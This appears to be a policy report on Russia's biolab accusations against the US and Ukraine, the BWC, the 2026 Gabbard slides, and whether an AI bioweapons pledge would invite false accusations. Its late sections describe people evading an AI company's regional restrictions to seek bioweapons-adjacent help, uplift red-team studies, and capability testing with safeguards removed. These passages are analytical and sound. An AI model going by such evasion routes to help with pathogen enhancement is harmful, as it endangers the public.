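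By Tucker's standards, the United States was entitled to ask the Soviet Union to explain Sverdlovsk in 1980, though it could not yet prove a breach. If other governments had routinely dismissed such accusations, they would have cleared the Soviet Union while Biopreparat was still developing weapons.

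## What did the accusations achieve after they were rejected?

Russia's accusations had effects even though they led to neither a finding nor an investigation in 2022. A minority of Americans believed them early on, and the dispute kept the treaty's members from agreeing on a final declaration at their next review conference. Russia has also kept raising the same questions. In June 2026 the head of US intelligence released slides about the laboratories. Russian officials have cited the slides ever since as confirmation, though they contain no evidence of weapons work.

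### Belief in the United States

Two American polls covered the claim in March 2022, with quite different results. Ipsos (2022) asked people whether each statement in a list was true or false, or if they didn't know. One was "The United States has biological weapon labs in Ukraine". Ten per cent called it true, 33 per cent called it false and 57 per cent did not know. Seventeen per cent of Republicans called it true, compared with 5 per cent of Democrats. The poll ran from 18 to 21 March, according to Michigan Public's *Most Americans don't like Biden's Ukraine response and worry about inflation* (2022).

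A week later, from 26 to 29 March, YouGov (2022) surveyed 1,500 adult citizens. About a quarter thought the theory was probably or definitely true, including 32 per cent of Republicans and 20 per cent of Democrats. People who liked QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, were more likely to believe Russia's claims about the war.

Belief is unlikely to have more than doubled in a week. YouGov counted people who thought the claim was only probably true as believers, while Ipsos asked people to choose between true, false and not knowing. YouGov also describes the theory as one about American *funding* of weapons laboratories, which is easier to confuse with the real programme.

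More people accepted the claim than accepted other Russian stories. Only 2 per cent told Ipsos that Ukraine had started the war by attacking Russia, and the same share said that Nazis or neo-Nazis governed Ukraine. One likely reason is that the laboratories were real and the Pentagon had paid for some of them, so a person who half remembered a news report might have called the claim true.

Both polls came months before the Geneva meeting and the Security Council vote, so they can't show whether those events changed anyone's mind. They are also weak evidence that Russia caused the belief. Fortune (2022) reported in mid-March that the claim was uniting COVID-19 conspiracy theorists, QAnon followers and some supporters of Donald Trump, and many Americans may have heard it from them. To measure Russia's own influence, researchers would probably need to ask the same question of similar people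 who had and had not seen Russian material.

The answers of the 57 per cent who did not know are hard to interpret. They could mean that a campaign to confuse people had worked, or that these people had never thought about Ukrainian laboratories. Both polls also covered only Americans, so they don't measure opinion in the African, Asian and Latin American countries whose governments Russia was trying to win over.

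### How far the claim spread online

Studies of social media measure how far a message travelled, not how many people believed it. *The Dynamics of Political Narratives During the Russian Invasion of Ukraine* (2023) used keywords about the laboratories to find 4,494 Twitter accounts that had posted about them in March and April 2022. The researchers then collected everything those accounts posted in the period, more than four million tweets, and mapped who had retweeted whom. This is a good way to trace how people passed stories on, but the sample can't show how common the claim was on Twitter, because the researchers picked accounts that had mentioned the laboratories. A keyword search can also pick up people who were mocking or correcting the claim.

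In *Comparative Analysis of Engagement, Themes, and Causality of Ukraine-Related Debunks and Disinformation*, Singh et al. (2022) sorted false tweets about Ukraine by topic. Tweets about weapons laboratories and infected migratory birds formed one of several clusters, separate from the one about NATO.

The largest figures cover pro-Russian messages of all kinds, not just those about laboratories. In *Russian propaganda on social media during the 2022 invasion of Ukraine*, Geissler, Bär and colleagues (2022) collected 349,455 such messages. They estimate that these drew about 251,000 retweets and reached around 14.4 million users, and that bots did a disproportionate share of the early spreading. Users counted as reached may have scrolled past the messages, and most of the messages may not have been about laboratories.

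China's state media helped spread the story outside Russia. They had published at least 74 English-language Facebook posts mentioning it by the time AP-NORC's *Most in US fear Ukraine war misinformation* appeared. The number of posts is good evidence of effort, but it is not evidence that they persuaded anyone.

### A review conference without a declaration

BWC members opened their Ninth Review Conference on 28 November 2022, less than four weeks after the Security Council vote. At these conferences, members normally review the treaty article by article and adopt a final declaration by consensus. Because the treaty is short and no court interprets it, members rely on these declarations to record how they agree to read it, for example that it bans the use of biological weapons.

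In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention could not agree on a review of how the treaty was working. Any review of Articles V and VI had to deal with the procedures under those articles, both of which Russia had just used. Russia wanted its questions treated as unresolved, which the United States, Ukraine and their supporters would not accept. The same governments had avoided this dispute in September by leaving any judgment out of the Geneva report, but that is much harder to do in a document meant to assess the treaty.

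The damage was limited. The interpretations that members agreed on at earlier conferences still stand, and this conference created the working group that is now discussing verification. Members had disagreed for years about verification and the sharing of technology, so they might have failed to finish a declaration anyway. But they missed the chance to update a shared text from 2016, and the field had changed a good deal in those six years.

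In August 2023 Russia resubmitted its questions to the working group. The group's job is to propose ways of strengthening the treaty, not to decide whether a member has broken it, and the United States already considered the consultation closed. Russia was therefore unlikely to get a new answer, but it got its accusation into the papers of another BWC body.

Oleg Postnikov, a director at the Russian foreign ministry, later demanded that Washington and Kyiv resolve the dispute, calling it a serious irritant that undermined the BWC and global biosecurity, News.ru reported. His description of the effect is fair, though Russia had done a great deal to cause the dispute.

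### What happened to the laboratories

The war clearly harmed the Ukrainian laboratories, but it is harder to say what the accusations did to them, because none of the harm described here required a false accusation. Russian troops occupied some sites, and Ukrainian scientists destroyed samples at others. Russia also took possession of two Ukrainian laboratories in 2014 and has refused Ukraine access since, according to an undated fact sheet from DTRA, the Pentagon agency that runs the biological threat reduction work.

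The accusations changed how the Pentagon had to talk about the programme. In its fact sheet, DTRA says it sponsors no gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. It also denies sponsoring "human experimentation", which a disease surveillance programme would not normally need to mention. According to DTRA, Russia made similar claims daily, mostly about the Lugar Center in Georgia and a reference laboratory in Kazakhstan.

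A government that accepts American help with its laboratories can now expect similar accusations from Russia. Georgia had to spend months preparing for the visit it hosted in 2018, and the accusations continued afterwards. This could well discourage other countries from accepting help, but the effect would be hard to measure, because a health ministry that turns down a grant for fear of being accused has little reason to announce it.

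By 2026, partners also had reason to worry about the United States itself. The State Department page explaining the programme in Ukraine, published in April 2020, is no longer available, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Tulsi Gabbard's last pass to Russia* (2026). In May 2025, President Trump signed an order to end federal funding of gain-of-function research around the world. American arguments about the origin of COVID-19 probably contributed more to these changes than anything Russia said in Geneva.

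### Two investigations in May 2026

On 11 May 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, told the *New York Post* that her office was investigating more than 120 foreign laboratories that American taxpayers had helped fund. Legal Insurrection's *Gabbard Reveals Declassified Records of U.S.-Funded Biolabs Abroad* reports that she linked the inquiry to the pandemic and to Trump's order.

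Gabbard had already raised the subject in March 2022, when, as a former congresswoman, she released a video about "25 to 30 U.S.-funded biolabs in Ukraine". She called for a ceasefire around them until they were secured and the pathogens destroyed. Russian state television praised her. She later said she had not accused Ukraine or the United States of wrongdoing and was worried about the laboratories' security.

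Russia's Investigative Committee, which handles serious criminal cases, made a much stronger claim the same month. Its spokesperson, Svetlana Petrenko, told a security forum that investigators had obtained data showing that the Pentagon had financed the development of biological weapons with the help of Ukrainian health ministry staff. The committee had opened a case in 2022 under the Russian law against developing, producing and stockpiling weapons of mass destruction. The Indian Express carried Petrenko's remarks from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

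Petrenko said the case involved the military use of plague, anthrax, brucellosis and tularaemia. Russia had already raised pathogens like these in Geneva, and the list is no better evidence of a hostile purpose now than it was then. She described no document or witness that an outsider could check. The investigators work for one of the parties to the dispute, even though a criminal case sounds more serious than a set of diplomatic questions.

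### What Gabbard released

On 12 June Gabbard published four slides and a statement, *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026). Her office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), coordinates the American intelligence agencies. It announced new evidence that the US government had long funded more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries. It claimed that powerful people had covered up the laboratories' existence, locations and funding, and that some of the laboratories had done dangerous gain-of-function research with very little oversight.

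The slides (ODNI, 2026) cover only Ukraine. The first shows part of a redacted intelligence memo on a veterinary institute in Kharkiv. The EurAsian Times quotes the memo's assessment that the institute "probably houses at least some dangerous pathogens" and remains vulnerable to Russian seizure, damage or information operations. The memo also cites safety problems in areas where staff handled *Brucella*, the bacteria that cause brucellosis, and mentions that Russia had accused the United States of weapons work in a basement laboratory at the institute.

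The second slide has a map and the heading "Over 40 Labs Built and Supported". It lists American training for Ukrainian scientists and "Storage of BW Pathogens from Soviet Era", where BW stands for biological weapons or warfare. The germs listed include anthrax, plague, Ebola, Marburg and swine fever.

The third slide lists what the United States spent on four laboratories, about $9.25 million in total. The most expensive, at the Odesa anti-plague institute, cost just under $3.5 million and had held a permit to work with pathogens since September 2010. For two of the others, the slide lists the permit as "in progress" and cites an embassy website, so this information was already public.

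A diagram on the last slide, headed "Web of Connections to U.S. BW Defense Industry", links Ukrainian institutes to American agencies, universities and companies. A caption says the United States paid a Ukrainian scientist to study the genome of bird flu and other highly infectious viruses.

The text on these slides contains no allegation that anyone in Ukraine was developing a weapon. The phrase about Soviet-era pathogens comes closest, but it fits the American programme's stated purpose of securing old collections. "BW Defense" refers to protection against biological weapons, which the treaty allows. Even Legal Insurrection, which is sympathetic to Gabbard, told readers that the slides show no evidence that the pathogens were part of weapons development.

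The statement and the slides don't match well. Raymond (2026) points out in *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'* that the documents don't mention 120 laboratories in 30 countries or gain-of-function research. Raymond also writes that they don't mention US funding, but the third slide has a column for it.

Most of what the slides show was already public. In 2022 the Pentagon counted 46 Ukrainian sites, a more exact figure than the slides' "over 40". It had also put its spending in Ukraine at about $200 million since 2005, according to Reason's *Tulsi Gabbard's Not-So-Shocking Revelation of U.S.-Funded Veterinary Biolabs in Ukraine* (2026). Reason traces the release's table of research projects to a contractor's public report from 2019. Many of the projects dealt with diseases of livestock and wild animals. The memo on the Kharkiv institute,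 which is about safety and Russian interference, does seem to be new.

### The case for and against the release

Gabbard complained about secrecy and safety, and part of her complaint is reasonable. The Kharkiv institute is in a city that Russian forces have repeatedly attacked. If it held dangerous pathogens and had weak safety procedures, the Americans who had funded such laboratories should have been asking about it. Victoria Nuland had raised a similar worry with the Senate in March 2022.

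Gabbard also had some grounds to feel unfairly treated. Fox News' *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified data on US-funded foreign biolabs* reports that her supporters thought critics had dismissed legitimate questions about oversight. In 2022 Senator Mitt Romney accused her of "treasonous lies". Yet the main factual claim in her video was that the United States had funded 25 to 30 laboratories in Ukraine, which was fewer than the number of sites the Pentagon itself counted.

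The charge of a cover-up is much weaker. American officials had denied that the United States owned or ran weapons laboratories in Ukraine, but they had openly acknowledged Ukrainian research facilities, according to DisinfoWatch, which tracks Russian disinformation. Officials could have been clearer, since a listener could easily have taken a short denial about "US biolabs" to mean that there were no laboratories at all. But the US government had published the number of sites and how much it spent on them, so it was not hiding that they existed.

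The slides do not support the claim about gain-of-function research, and DTRA denies that its own programme involved any. Some of the other laboratories on Gabbard's list may have done such work, but her office did not name any of them in the statement, so nobody could check.

Pandora Report (2026), a newsletter by biodefence academics, wrote that none of the material came from a finished intelligence product or substantiated her allegations. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine denies biolab claims as Habbard map mislocates Kyiv* (2026) reports that the map put Kyiv where Odesa is and labelled one city "Cherniv", apparently meaning Chernivtsi.

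A more serious accusation is that Gabbard's office used Russian material. Laura Loomer, a conservative activist, said that several graphics closely resembled ones that Russia had published. Pandora Report states as fact that the last two slides came directly from a Russian disinformation briefing. DisinfoWatch says only that the office may have reused a graphic that Russia submitted to the Security Council in 2022, and that this is unconfirmed. Some of the information came from an American contractor, Black & Veatch, whose documents Russia had also circulated, so both governments might have copied from the same original. Either way, someone in the office should have noticed the resemblance before putting an intelligence agency's logo on the slides.

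Gabbard also ordered the intelligence agencies to collect more information on US-supported laboratories overseas. She said this had already produced details of clinical trials that raised ethical and security concerns. The laboratories may benefit if this leads to better safety checks. But foreign scientists who joined an American programme to make their laboratories more open may resent American intelligence agencies investigating those laboratories.

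### How Russia used the slides

Pro-Russian networks reacted to the release within days. A group that tracks Russian bots counted at least six fake videos about it in one day from a single network, Matryoshka, according to the Kyiv Independent. Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokesperson, said the release was exactly what she and the defence ministry had been talking about.

On 19 June the defence ministry claimed that Gabbard had proved its case. According to the Russian state broadcaster RT, Lieutenant General Alexei Rtishchev, who now holds Kirillov's old post, called the documents further proof that Kyiv had broken its obligations under the BWC. He promised to press for an explanation in international forums. Rtishchev also said that Gabbard's statement confirmed Russian claims that the Democratic Party had created a legal basis for funding military biological research.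 In her statement, Gabbard accuses Biden officials of lying about the laboratories, but she does not mention any such law or accuse Ukraine of breaking the treaty.

Gabbard left office the same day, but Russia continued to use her material. On 23 September Lavrov raised his "serious questions" about military-biological work abroad. The Ukrainian outlet Focus noted that he did not name a country. The next day his deputy, Sergei Ryabkov, said Russia had put dozens of questions to Ukraine and the United States and received no official answers, Interfax reported. He added that recent developments in the United States had largely confirmed what Russian specialists had found.

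Ryabkov's first claim is wrong, because both countries replied at length in Geneva. He would have had a stronger case if he had said that some of the answers were incomplete.

Ukraine's reply was loosely worded too. Its Centre for Countering Disinformation said Russia had offered no proof that "US biolabs in Ukraine" existed, according to LB.ua. That is a fair summary of the evidence if the phrase means American weapons laboratories. But many people use it for the Ukrainian laboratories that the Pentagon openly funded, and to them the statement sounds like the kind of denial Gabbard had complained about.

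Russia raised the matter at the UN again on 20 October. Foreign ministry official Konstantin Vorontsov told the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that an analysis of the Ukrainian projects pointed to the development of biological weapons components near Russia's border. He cited Gabbard as support. According to the Russian newspaper Vzglyad, he also said that data from US national intelligence directly labelled the Odesa laboratory as a place of "bioweapons storage".

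The closest wording to Vorontsov's in the slides' text is the line about storing Soviet-era pathogens, but pathogens left over from the Soviet programme would be better evidence of Moscow's past work than of any Ukrainian plans. Even a label with his exact words would be poor evidence on a map that shows Kyiv in the wrong place.

The claim became stronger again as the news spread. The Cuban station Radio Santa Cruz ran a report from the news agency Prensa Latina, *Diplomático ruso*, which quotes Vorontsov as saying that the development of components "took place or continues". But the report's opening sentence has him saying that it took place *and* continues. Últimas Noticias, a Venezuelan newspaper, reported that the analysis confirmed this and that revelations from American intelligence supported Russia. Cuba and Venezuela had both given Russia some support in Geneva, so these reports may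 have reached few people who weren't already hearing Moscow's version.

### What Russia gained without winning a vote

Russia's clearest success has been keeping the subject on the international agenda for four years. It could do so because the Geneva meeting ended without a conclusion and the Security Council never investigated. A formal finding that Ukraine had complied would have made Ryabkov's and Vorontsov's speeches harder to give, though they might have given them anyway.

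Russia also obtained American documents to quote. It could not have counted on this in 2022, and no public evidence shows that it arranged the release. Gabbard had her own reasons for releasing them, mostly to do with the pandemic and how critics at home had treated her. But Russia had been repeating the charge for so long that its officials could fit her slides into it within a week.

Russia seems to have only partly achieved some of its other aims. It wanted the Pentagon out of laboratories near its borders, and the US government has become more suspicious of such work, though largely for domestic reasons. If Russia hoped to distract Americans from the invasion, it had little success, at least at the start. In the Ipsos poll, 83 per cent rejected the idea that Ukraine had attacked first.

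Russia has not obtained an investigation or the binding protocol it says it wants, and it has lost some credibility with the states that examined its evidence. But repeating the accusation does Russia little harm, and it can block any consensus that would close the matter.

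## What have states promised and alleged about AI and biological weapons?

No government seems to have publicly pledged not to use AI to develop biological or chemical weapons. One of the many national statements at BWC and UN disarmament meetings may contain such a pledge, but if so, it has attracted little notice. Governments mostly talk about stopping others, such as terrorists, from misusing AI in biology. States have begun making accusations even without a pledge. Russia claims that Western-linked laboratories use AI to speed up work on pathogens, and the United States has said that China could probably use AI for weapons work.

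### Promises about other people

An AI disavowal has to cover what the state itself will do. A promise to keep terrorists away from dangerous AI models is useful, but a government could honour it while running its own weapons programme.

The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan is concerned with terrorists. It says AI could create "new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens", a passage quoted in CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. That September, President Trump told the UN that his government would use AI to help uphold the ban on biological weapons. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed the announcement. Trump's promise concerns American conduct, but it does not rule out using AI for a weapon.

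Unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts have also focused on terrorists. The *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026), which NTI issued with CACDA, a Chinese arms control association, calls for cooperation to "prevent non-state actors from misusing modern biology". This focus suits both countries, since each wants to stop terrorists and neither has to discuss its own laboratories. The statement doesn't bind either government.

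INHR and CNAS (2025), two non-governmental organisations, ran another expert group. It met in Geneva, Shanghai and elsewhere, then sent proposals to governments. Its members also spoke only for themselves.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) came out of a meeting of more than 50 experts in Washington in June 2025. Some of them thought that specialised biological design tools could extend what sophisticated actors can do, and the most sophisticated actors in this field have been governments. The paper's five policy options cover testing AI models, funding research, screening orders for synthetic DNA, controlling access to models and coordinating American agencies, but none would require a state to renounce anything.

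Governments have been more willing to make promises about their own use of AI with nuclear weapons than with biological ones. At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, 60 of the 100 countries attending adopted a non-binding text with a pledge to "maintain human control and involvement" in decisions about using nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). China did not sign, but Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed much the same principle two months later.

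The Seoul text also stresses the need to keep AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction by states as well as terrorists. This may be the closest governments have come to disavowing the use of AI for biological weapons, but no signatory says in the text that its own scientists will refrain.

It has been hard to get the biggest powers to sign even general texts on military AI. In February 2026, about a third of the countries at another summit agreed to a declaration on AI in warfare, but the United States and China opted out, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Several attendees said tensions between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements.

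### Proposals for a ban

The most direct proposal has come from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In September 2026 he called for a ban on using AI to produce biological weapons and on companies letting their customers do so, according to the Greek news site Enikos, which drew on an analysis in the *New York Times*. The first ban would apply to governments, while the second is closer to the duty that BWC members already have under Article IV to prevent banned activity on their territory.

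*The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, proposes a vaguer rule, that AI systems must "never erode" the barriers against using nuclear and biological weapons. A secretariat adopted the principles after discussions among more than 100 specialists. The rule applies to AI systems and covers the use of weapons, whereas Russia's charge in Geneva was about their development.

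*Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) dismisses calls for an international agreement on the subject as "disconnected from reality". That is harsh, but it has some support, since the United States and China have been reluctant to sign much milder texts. Others would rather deal with AI within the existing Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that measures to strengthen the BWC must cover AI-enabled risks as well as threats to agriculture and equipment.

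### What Article I already covers

A disavowal would mostly repeat a duty that BWC members already have, because Article I covers biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production". Lalitha Sundaram, who works on biosecurity at Cambridge, calls the use of AI "immaterial" to whether the treaty applies. She says the same of the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose ban also depends on purpose.

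If a military laboratory uses an AI model to design a toxin for use against enemy troops, and then makes it, the state has breached Article I, just as it would have if its scientists had designed the toxin without AI. If the laboratory uses the model to design an antidote, the state has broken neither the treaty nor any sensible version of the pledge.

A pledge could still add a little. It would be a new promise for the few states outside the BWC, which had 189 members by April 2026, according to La Nouvelle Tribune (2026), a newspaper in Benin. A clear pledge could also make it harder for a state to argue that a virus design that exists only as a computer file is not yet a biological agent. That argument is already weak, because designing a weapon is normally the first stage of developing one.

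It would be difficult to say which weapons programmes a promise about AI covers and which it leaves to the treaty. Sundaram thinks AI is likely to help with design, while testing and production still depend on practical skills that are hard to learn from instructions. She cites a March 2025 report by the US National Academies, which found that AI tools could help design toxins and other molecules but could not yet modify or create pathogens.

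That finding quickly became outdated. Enikos reports that in August 2026 scientists announced they had used AI to create viruses that had never existed in nature. As AI becomes part of ordinary laboratory software, almost any new weapons programme would probably use it somewhere. A pledge not to use AI for biological weapons would then mean much the same as a pledge not to make them, which BWC members have already given.

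### Medvedev's 300 laboratories

On 9 April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chair of Russia's Security Council, told a Russian government commission on biological threats that the West was using AI in a network of laboratories that he said broke the BWC. Medvedev is the former president who took Russia out of the Moscow science centre.

The state news agency RIA Novosti quotes him in Russian as saying that Western countries, especially the United States, had built up more than 300 medical laboratories in Asia, Africa and Europe. He said their work was completely opaque and in effect violated the convention. RIA paraphrases, rather than quotes, his claim that the laboratories collect biological material, study how viruses and the most dangerous diseases spread, and use AI and synthetic biology, which make it possible to develop pathogens faster.

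The English version from TASS is slightly stronger, saying that the laboratories use these technologies "to expedite the development of pathogens". This makes faster development the reason for using the technologies, rather than something they allow, as in the Russian. Neither agency quotes Medvedev directly on AI, so it is unclear which he meant.

Neither agency reports any evidence for the claim. La Nouvelle Tribune wrote that he had presented no documents and that the United States and NATO had not yet replied. The reports do not name a laboratory, a pathogen or an AI system, so there was little to reply to.

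The legal argument is also weak. In the words RIA quotes, Medvedev infers a violation directly from secrecy, but the BWC does not oblige members to open their laboratories. His point about AI does not show a violation either, because laboratories can use AI to track disease. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the Pentagon has openly announced a project to do this. Work to develop pathogens faster would be a better reason for concern, but scientists also alter viruses to study vaccines, so Medvedev would still need evidence of a hostile purpose.

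His figures changed within weeks. In March he had written in the Russian magazine *Expert* that the United States had about 400 dual-use laboratories "of BSL (biosafety level) class". The Insider, an independent Russian outlet, pointed out that the phrase means very little without a number. Level 1 requires only a gown and gloves, and the world has far more than 400 such laboratories. Level 4 is for viruses like Ebola, and there are only a few dozen laboratories at that level.

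The Insider suspects that the figure of 400 came from the 336 that China's state news agency, Xinhua, published in 2020. Medvedev may have been counting something different when he gave the lower number in April, since he now spoke of medical laboratories. That number is still more than double the roughly 120 that Tulsi Gabbard's office announced in June.

AI may have been a late addition to the story. The *Expert* article listed AI and biotechnology as separate dangers, and the passage The Insider quotes about American laboratories mentions synthetic biology but not AI. Medvedev also suggested there that the zombie apocalypse of *The Last of Us*, an American video game and television series, might become less of a fantasy. By September Sergei Ryabkov had returned to the older complaint about unanswered questions, and Kommersant's account of his remarks does not mention AI.

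### What the United States said about China

The American claim is more cautious, though some of the press coverage was not. The BWC section of the State Department's *2025 Arms Control Treaty Compliance Report* (2025) has separate entries on China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. The department wrote that China "probably is capable of using publicly available" AI tools to advance work related to biological weapons.

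This is a judgement about ability. Almost any country with good biologists and an internet connection could probably do the same with public tools, so the sentence is weak evidence of what China is doing or intends to do. The preceding sentence is also a judgement about ability, namely that China probably can't make complex scientific equipment without Western innovation.

By the next day, the claim had become stronger, with the Washington Times (2025) reporting that China's military "is using artificial intelligence" in its research on germs and toxins. Othot (2025), in *China May Be Integrating AI into its Bioweapons Program*, was more tentative but still went beyond the sentence he quoted. A reader of either headline or summary could easily miss that the department had written about what China could do.

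The department had other reasons for suspicion. According to The Washington Times, the department said that China's military had continued research with potential military applications in 2024, and repeated an earlier complaint about details Beijing had not disclosed. These concerns may be justified, but the sentence about AI isn't evidence for them, because China would have access to the same public tools even if it had no weapons programme. China denies having such a programme, and there is no known Chinese response to the AI point specifically.

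Medvedev and the State Department both relied on the BWC because they had no AI pledge to cite. Governments can bring AI into an accusation without such a pledge. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, and there are probably others. Chinese officials have complained about American laboratories for years and may well have mentioned AI. Nobody has independently investigated Medvedev's charge or the State Department's, so the thin evidence does not show that the United States or China is innocent.

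### What an AI company can see

AI companies may be able to provide better evidence than either government did, because they can see some of what scientists ask their models to do. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had stopped five cases in which people used its Claude models for research that could support biological weapons (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*).

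In one case, from May, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for a project that would have made chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes, more transmissible. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. It also found that the request had come through a service for getting around the company's regional restrictions.

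This is much more specific than anything Medvedev offered, but it does not establish what the work was for. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not always tell weapons research from legitimate medical research, and said it had blocked the activity as a precaution. It also said the researchers had hidden what they were doing. The concealment is suspicious, but anyone in a country where Claude is unavailable has another reason to hide. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its safeguards work.

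Anthropic did not name the countries or institutions, so outsiders can't check the cases and no government can be held responsible for them. But it shared findings with government authorities, any of which could use the material in its own accusation.

The press coverage has already made such an accusation easier to imagine. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* opens with the biological research, but the only weapons cases it ties to users in China, Russia and Yemen are six separate ones about conventional arms, such as firearms and missiles.

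## Would a pledge not to use AI for biological weapons invite false accusations?

A pledge would probably change the wording of false accusations more than their number. Russia has accused the United States for years without an AI pledge to cite, and its accusations already mention AI. But a vague pledge could make ordinary research easier to present as a breach, and the people who publish most honestly about risks would probably suffer most.

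A pledge might make false accusations more common, more believable, or more damaging. One of these effects can occur without the others. A government could make twice as many accusations and persuade fewer people, because listeners learn to discount them. An accusation that hardly anyone believes can still do harm if it leads a health ministry to turn down foreign help to avoid being named in the next one.

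No government seems to have made such a pledge, so nobody can directly measure whether one would invite false accusations. The best evidence comes from accusations about AI made without a pledge, and from pledges about other weapons.

### How a pledge could help an accuser

Under the BWC, an accuser has to show that work on a pathogen has no peaceful purpose. A loosely worded AI pledge could remove that requirement. Suppose a government promises not to use AI in any work that "could contribute to" biological weapons. Almost any model of how a virus infects human cells could contribute to such weapons, so an accuser would only have to prove that the model exists, and the government may well have announced it. Under a pledge not to use AI to develop biological weapons, the accuser would still have to show what the work was for.

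Even the narrower promise would help an accuser somewhat. The accuser could present a "broken AI pledge" as news when audiences are tired of hearing that the treaty was broken, and hypocrisy is easier to explain on television than the treaty's purpose test.

Accusers have already used agreements meant to prevent weapons work against the parties that made them. Kyiv Post reports that in June 2026 a Russian general linked the alleged military work in Ukraine to the 2005 agreement on keeping pathogens away from weapons makers. He also claimed that Ukrainian staff had only limited access to some of the research. If true, this would make it hard for Ukraine to vouch for all of the research.

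Changing a promise can also attract suspicion. TASS's *AI poses threat to global biological security* reports a speech in Sochi by Anna Popova, the head of Russia's public health watchdog. She warned that AI could help create biological weapons, and noted that the American company OpenAI had dropped its ban on military uses of ChatGPT. OpenAI's revised policy still barred customers from using the service to develop weapons. Popova could point to a change only because OpenAI had once had the ban. A government that later narrowed an AI pledge, even to correct bad drafting, could expect similar suspicion.

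States that refused to sign would also be exposed to false accusations. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, describes how Russia and China tied their complaints about American laboratories to the call for a binding protocol, which many countries support. The article suggests that this may have made the complaints more appealing. An accuser could do the same with a popular AI pledge by signing it first, without giving anything up, and then asking what its rival had to hide. Its signature would be little proof of its own compliance, since the Soviet Union joined the BWC and kept a secret biological weapons program.

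The accused state would also have to prove that it had not used AI for biological weapons. It could let visitors inspect its computers, but a model is a file that someone can copy and run elsewhere, so visitors who found nothing would learn only about the machines they saw.

AI work leaves some records that a freezer of anthrax does not, such as training data and logs of what scientists asked a model to do. These could go a long way toward helping an innocent state convince a fair-minded observer. But the state would choose which logs to release, and it might have good reasons to withhold some. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare partly because the openness needed to catch cheating can also expose a state's military secrets. Companies have secrets to protect too, and an AI company would probably guard its best model at least as closely as Pfizer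 guarded its secrets from Russian visitors in the 1990s.

### Research that looks like weapons work

Scientists keep dangerous viruses in freezers so that they can recognise and treat the diseases, and they train AI models on the viruses' genomes for much the same reason. Genome language models learn patterns in genetic code, much as chatbots learn patterns in text. A vaccine group might use one to work out which changes in a virus to prepare for, but the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, warns that these models could also help someone make a virus spread more easily or evade immunity.

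The problem extends to models that have little to do with pathogens. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from an institute at the US National Defense University, points out that people could use models built for designing medicines to design harmful agents. Anthropic tests its Claude models on designing proteins to order, including proteins that must attach to other proteins, which is how many medicines and some toxins work. An outsider who learned only that a military laboratory had a good protein model would know almost nothing about why the laboratory wanted it.

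Biodefence is harder to justify in public because defenders have to imagine attacks. In the second part of the INSS essay, DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano (2025) recommend war games with AI to prepare for rivals that find new ways to hide weapons research or tamper with disease surveillance. A team in such a game has to play the rival, and if it does this well, its notes will be a useful guide to hiding a weapons programme. A foreign government that obtained the notes would have a real reason to worry, even if the American purpose was entirely defensive.

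The third kind of ambiguous work is testing whether an AI model could help an attacker. Researchers call this help "uplift", meaning how much more people can do with the model than without it. To measure it, somebody has to ask the model for help with an attack, or with a harmless task that resembles part of one.

Russia has already made an accusation that seems to be about such a test. General Kirillov said that RAND, an American research organisation, had "used artificial intelligence capabilities to plan large-scale biological attacks", according to TASS. He called this inconsistent with Washington's commitment to prevent the spread of biological weapons. He probably meant a study in which RAND had teams play attackers, some with an AI model and the internet and some with the internet alone. RAND published the results, and found no significant difference between the two groups' plans.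 If so, Kirillov took a test of whether AI would help terrorists and presented it as an American plan to attack someone.

Disputes about uplift are also hard to settle with data. The experts who met in Washington in 2025 told the Federation of American Scientists that biological results vary with local conditions and depend on practical skills that chatbot tests don't measure. One of them noted that research shaping policy that year was published in 2024 and used models from 2022. An accused state that cites a reassuring test may therefore be told, often correctly, that the test is out of date.

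### How to misread a system card

AI companies often publish a system card with a new model, describing what it can do and how they tested it. Anthropic published one for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. In its public summary, Anthropic (2026) says it treats the model as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. This is the lower of the company's two thresholds. The higher one is for novel weapons, and Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 does not reach it.

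A hostile reader could summarise this by saying that an American company admitted its AI can help people make biological weapons, tested it with the safeguards switched off, and then put it on sale.

Each part of that has some basis in the summary, but the whole is badly misleading. Anthropic calls its treatment of the model conservative, meaning that it assumed the ability as a precaution and did not claim to have proved it. When it discussed a similar model, Claude Mythos 5.1, it wrote that it was difficult to be fully confident that any model passes the lower threshold. It ran the tests without the product's safeguards to find out what the underlying model could do. The version on sale has filters meant to block requests for this kind of help.

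A hostile reader would also have no reason to mention Opus 5.5's failures. Experts who tested it on novel weapons found that it struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented papers because it relied on their abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users outside the field did not notice.

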